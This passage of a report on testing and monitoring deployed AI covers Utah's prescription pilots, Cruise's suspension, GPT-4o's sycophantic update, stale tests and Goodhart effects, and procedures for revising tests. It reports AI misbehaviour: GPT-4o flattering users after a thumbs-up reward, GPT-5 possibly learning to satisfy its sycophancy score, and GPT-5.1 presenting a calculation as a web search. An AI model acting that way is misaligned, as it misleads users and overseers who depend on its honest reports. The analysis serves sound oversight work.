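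The table draws on the Utah Office of AI Policy's signed contract with Doctronic, titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and on the office's comparison of the renewal pilots. It also draws on ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which summarises Nolla's announcement.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
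|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians check before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians each |
| Physicians check every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Physicians check a sample | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | 10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians needed | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

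ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives shorter review intervals for Nolla, but the office's FAQ also describes two physicians at the start and monthly samples of at least 10% at the end.

To advance, Nolla must also have written state approval and no serious adverse events. Under the FAQ, the system must also miss no *hard stops*, which are conditions, such as pregnancy, that require it to block the prescription or hand the case to a person. A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage, however much time has passed. These requirements fully qualify as value-based tests, since the value is safety and the state approved the limits beforehand.

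The samples are small for the conclusions drawn from them. Legion can advance with four disagreements in 250 requests, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of 3.6%. If ten of Nolla's first 100 patients have a condition that should trigger a hard stop, catching all ten shows only that the system misses fewer than about 26% of such cases. The limits can also hold back a system whose true performance meets them. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but a system with a true rate of exactly 96% would fall below 95% in about one in five groups of 100 patients.

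Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a physician who sees the AI's proposal may accept a prescription she would not have written herself. A single agreement rate does not show whether the system works equally well for different patients. This matters a good deal for acne, because Nolla's AI works partly from photographs of the face and skin tones vary.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter that strongly recommended stopping Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board has only an advisory role, and the state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state added that it could modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic did not meet its safety benchmarks.

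Refusing to suspend the pilot was reasonable while a physician approved every renewal, since a suspension would have protected few patients. An early status report, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. It rated the reported disagreements between the AI and physicians from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. But outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate attack, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The promise to cancel the pilot over missed benchmarks was also hard to enforce, because Doctronic's contract lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no limit for any of them.

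The state later restricted Doctronic's pilot without suspending it. Originally the AI could move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, even if nearly all of them were for blood pressure. Now each group of medicines moves to the second stage only after 250 prescriptions of its own. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of medicines. The FAQ does not link either change to a failed benchmark.

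In pilots like Nolla's, where the AI starts a treatment, the FAQ requires the company to report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. The FAQ sets no conditions for leaving full review. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, its contract lets the office demand fuller reports and a plan, and the contract becomes void if the plan is inadequate. The office can also end the contract at any time for any reason. Physicians can always renew prescriptions as they did before, so suspension is much less disruptive than it would be for the lender.

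Utah loosens oversight according to published tests, at least where the agreements contain figures. The one public request for a suspension was not based on those tests. Federal law could also end a pilot that passes all of them. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

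### Cruise's driverless permits

An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 led to California's best-known suspension of an AI system. A human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV had already asked Cruise in August, after a collision with a fire engine, to halve its fleet to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

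The DMV based the suspension on a general legal standard, unreasonable risk to the public, rather than a published numerical test. It applied that standard to one accident and to the company's account of it. An accident rate might not have justified the decision, because one accident barely changes a rate calculated over millions of miles. But this accident revealed that the car could move off with a person underneath it, a fault that every car running the same software could repeat.

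The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with no end date. It told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and kept the right to judge whether the company had done enough to get them back. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver and used it again in California in 2024, but it never regained the driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

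California has since added milder measures. Under a 2024 law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must forward it to the DMV. Revised rules that the DMV proposed in 2025 would give it options between a request and a full suspension, for example limiting a company's fleet size or operating area.

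### Two Anthropic models

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 was faster and harder to check. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

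Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals and do not depend on a model failing a test of fairness, privacy or safety. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore have no published test they could use to work out why the models had to be withdrawn, or whether the models or the government's assessment of them had changed by the time they returned.

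A bank whose chat assistant ran on one of these models would have lost the assistant for 19 days, however well it had done on the bank's own tests. To keep the service going, the bank would have needed a second model ready to take over and results for that model on the same tests.

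## What fixed tests miss and how tests are revised

The main objection to fixed tests is that people who write tests in advance can look only for failures they have thought of, so a system can pass every test the bank has written and still treat customers badly. General alarms for unusual behaviour only partly solve this problem. As Shen and colleagues point out, someone still has to specify what counts as unusual, so these alarms can miss unintended consequences too.

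### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. The table draws on OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the checks OpenAI ran before release.

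| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
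| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the model because of the good numbers, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, so staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

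This case supports the objection less than it seems to, because a fixed test might well have caught the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. But OpenAI had never turned that norm into a test for releases.

The user trial could not make up for the missing test, because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People who like flattery will tend to approve of it both in training data and in a trial. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

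Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence was not numerical. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports a sycophancy test on which the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, with lower scores being better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the model might partly have learned to satisfy the scoring method. Early figures from real conversations are therefore more convincing, and they showed 69% less sycophancy for free users and 75% less for paying users.

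### How tests go stale

A test that works well at first can later stop measuring the value it was designed for. One reason is Goodhart's law, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as what happens when a metric becomes a compliance target and people optimise for the metric rather than the outcome it was meant to capture.

In online advertising, for example, Japanese regulators searched Meta's public library of adverts to judge how well the company was tackling scams. According to internal documents described in a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam adverts, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted adverts that looked fraudulent. This removed some real scams, but it also made the results that regulators saw cleaner. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Meta rejected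 the charge of "regulatory theatre" and said the removals were genuine enforcement. Whatever Meta intended, the regulators could have made their test harder to anticipate by drawing new search terms at random each time.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) recommends requiring a system to pass on each of several dimensions, so that good accuracy cannot offset poor human control. A developer could still tune the system to raise each score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

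Users and uses also change. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI writes that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of even a year earlier. Safety tests designed mainly around malicious users would not cover a case in which a user asks whether to leave her husband and the model enthusiastically encourages her to.

A system update can introduce a fault that the existing tests don't cover. In April 2026 Anthropic told its coding tool, Claude Code, to write at most 25 words between actions and keep most final answers under 100 words. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. While investigating users' complaints, staff ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. This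 instruction reduced code quality, but a change of wording could also weaken a bank assistant's respect for privacy.

Finally, people's understanding of a value can shift. Tzeng and Dignum suggest that as awareness of environmental sustainability grows, AI systems may have to give it priority over other values. Suppose a delivery company tests its route planner for punctuality and fair working hours. If customers and drivers later expect low emissions as well, the company needs a new test, even though the old test results were correct.

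### Finding failures that nobody tested for

User complaints can reveal failures that no one defined in advance, but they are hard to interpret when only a few people are affected. In early August 2025, users began telling Anthropic that its Claude models were giving worse answers. The company didn't open an investigation until late August, and it eventually found three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

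One of the bugs affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If users complained about 1 in 1,000 normal answers and 1 in 100 faulty ones, 100,000 answers would produce about 100 complaints without the bug, 107 with 0.8% of answers faulty, and 244 with 16% faulty. The total would vary by about ten from chance alone, so nobody could have recognised the smaller increase from it. Sorting complaints by model, software version and type of problem makes a small fault easier to see.

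Incident reports cover failures at many organisations, so one bank can learn from another's mistake. Rao and colleagues mention public databases run by the OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT, but cite a finding that each uses its own criteria. Workshop participants told them that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Newspapers may report on a chatbot that invents a refund policy, but they probably won't report on one that slightly discourages thousands of people from applying for a loan, since none of those people can tell that it happened.

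In a field study, researchers observe a system where people use it, so they can see things the monitor doesn't record. A researcher in a bank branch might notice that loan officers approve the system's refusals without opening the file. Practitioners repeatedly asked NIST for guidance on such studies. One workshop participant complained that organisations can take months to approve even studies that are exempt from the rules on human subjects, and by then the bank may have replaced the system.

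Open-ended analysis of conversations can find patterns that no individual user would report. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), for example, describes how users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar after its release, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. The use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release.

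Months later, a further analysis found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. A training reward for playful language had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. This is a better example of an unforeseen failure than the GPT-4o update, because nobody would have thought to write a test for goblins. The habit was mostly harmless, but a harmful one could spread in the same way.

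OpenAI has also begun to use real conversations to search for unexpected behaviour before release. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains the method. Software strips identifying information from recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Other programs then check the replacements for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

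In a retrospective test, this search would have caught GPT-5.1 using its browser as a calculator while presenting the calculation as a web search. That was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour OpenAI identified in the conversations, so the test gives little evidence of how often the method would miss something. The evidence is stronger for known problems. Among those whose frequency changed substantially between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

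The method is not suited to rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. People may also ask a more capable model for different things than they asked for in old conversations.

### Turning a finding into a test

Developers can monitor a failure once they have defined it well enough to count it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company did this for conversations with users in mental distress. Staff mapped the possible harms, began to measure them, and had outside mental health experts review the definitions. Staff then retrained the model and measured again. OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

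OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how the October version of GPT-5 did on the new tests. OpenAI also ran them on the August version, which it had released before the tests existed. The last column gives the company's estimates for real conversations.

| New test | August version passed | October version passed | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in failures in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
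| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% | About 80% |

The improvement looks larger on the tests than in real use. One likely reason is that OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was almost bound to score poorly. The experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, so the scores depend partly on whose judgement the tests use.

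The bank can derive a test from a single complaint in a similar way. Suppose a customer reports that the chat assistant called her plan to borrow the maximum amount "a brilliant move". Staff could write a norm that the assistant should not encourage people to take on debt without mentioning the risk. The requirement might be that any reply praising a plan to borrow must also state the monthly payment and what happens if the customer misses one. The bank then sets a limit, for example that at most 1% of replies about borrowing plans may break this requirement.

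Staff should first run the test on the reply that prompted the complaint, because a test that passes that reply has missed the problem. They then need a fresh random sample of conversations to find out how common the problem is. Engineers should not test the assistant on conversations they used to retrain it.

### A procedure for changing tests

Revising a test is riskier than adding one, because the organisation can use a revision to get rid of an unwelcome result. The bank could require the following steps:

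1. The person who wants the change writes down the reason and the evidence for it.
2. The revised test gets a new version number, and the old version stays on file.
3. Staff run both versions on the same old records and list every verdict that differs.
4. Someone other than the system's owner approves or rejects the change.
5. The new version applies from a stated date, and earlier verdicts stay on record.

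*RAI Acceptance Testing*, guidance on responsible AI from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends recording the history of ethical tests, including who dealt with each problem and how. It also suggests appointing a test leader for each principle, who would review any bias that monitoring detects. At the bank, the chief risk officer should have to approve changes to tests, because the head of retail lending loses business when alarms stop the system.

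Suppose the bank applies its 10-point limit on the gap between men's and women's approval rates to all the decisions it made each quarter, so the figures have no sampling error. In the fourth quarter the gap reaches 11.4 points and the monitor reports a violation. A week later, the head of retail lending proposes raising the limit to 12 points, arguing that the current limit causes alarms about ordinary fluctuations. Staff apply both limits to the year's records.

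| Quarter | Gap | Version 1 (limit 10) | Version 2 (limit 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.8 points | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Second | 7.1 points | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Third | 9.2 points | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Fourth | 11.4 points | Violated | Satisfied |

The new limit changes only the verdict that caused the alarm. The stated reason, that the old limit was too sensitive to fluctuations, also doesn't fit the records. Fluctuations should have moved the gap up and down, but it rose every quarter and almost doubled over the year. The chief risk officer should reject the change and ask why the gap is growing. If the head of retail lending had overwritten the old limit, the dashboard would have shown four passes. The procedure can't stop a chief risk officer from giving in to pressure, but her approval would be on record next to this table.

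Sometimes an alarm reveals a faulty test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes a low score of 0.868 on hateful content. Staff traced it to requests to translate hateful text. OpenAI's policies allow such translations. The company left the score in the table and explained it in a note. If it revised the test to exclude translations, it would also need to rescore earlier models, whose results might improve too. Unlike the bank's claim about fluctuations, this explanation concerns a specific error that others can check by reading the requests.

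Even honest corrections can bias the results if staff look for mistakes only after the system fails a test. They will find mistakes that made the system look worse than it is and miss those that made it look better. To avoid this, the bank could have reviewers examine one passed result for every failed result they investigate.

Rerunning a test also requires records that contain the data the new version uses. Shen and colleagues ask what a system should log so that auditors can later check fairness for a group that nobody identified at the start, such as people with a particular combination of protected characteristics. If the bank has deleted the relevant data to protect privacy, the verdict for the earlier period should be "undecided".

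### Keeping results comparable

If the bank changes its tests often, it can't tell whether the system has improved or the test has become easier. But tests that stay fixed can become inadequate. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that AI standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Canada's directive on automated decisions has been through three rounds of review, and the government amended it in 2021 and 2023.

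Results can become hard to compare even if the written test stays the same. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI notes that users' conversations and its measurement software change over time. In its work on mental distress, OpenAI also warns that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

Running the old and new versions of a test together for a while preserves some comparability with earlier results. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI published results on both an old set of requests for forbidden content and a harder one. Its models had become nearly perfect on the old set, so small changes no longer showed up in the scores, and the company said it planned to stop publishing results on that set.

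The bank could let staff add a test or tighten a limit at any time, but loosen limits or retire tests only at a yearly review, because harmful failures need a quick response and fixing a slightly too strict limit can usually wait. The review has to remove outdated tests, or they will accumulate and cause more false alarms.

Rerunning a revised test on old records can also show how much of a change in the failure rate comes from the test itself. Suppose 1.5% of the assistant's replies failed the respect test in June, and 2.4% failed in July after the bank introduced a stricter version. If 2.3% of June's replies fail the stricter version, the new test accounts for 0.8 points of the increase, and worse replies account for the other 0.1.
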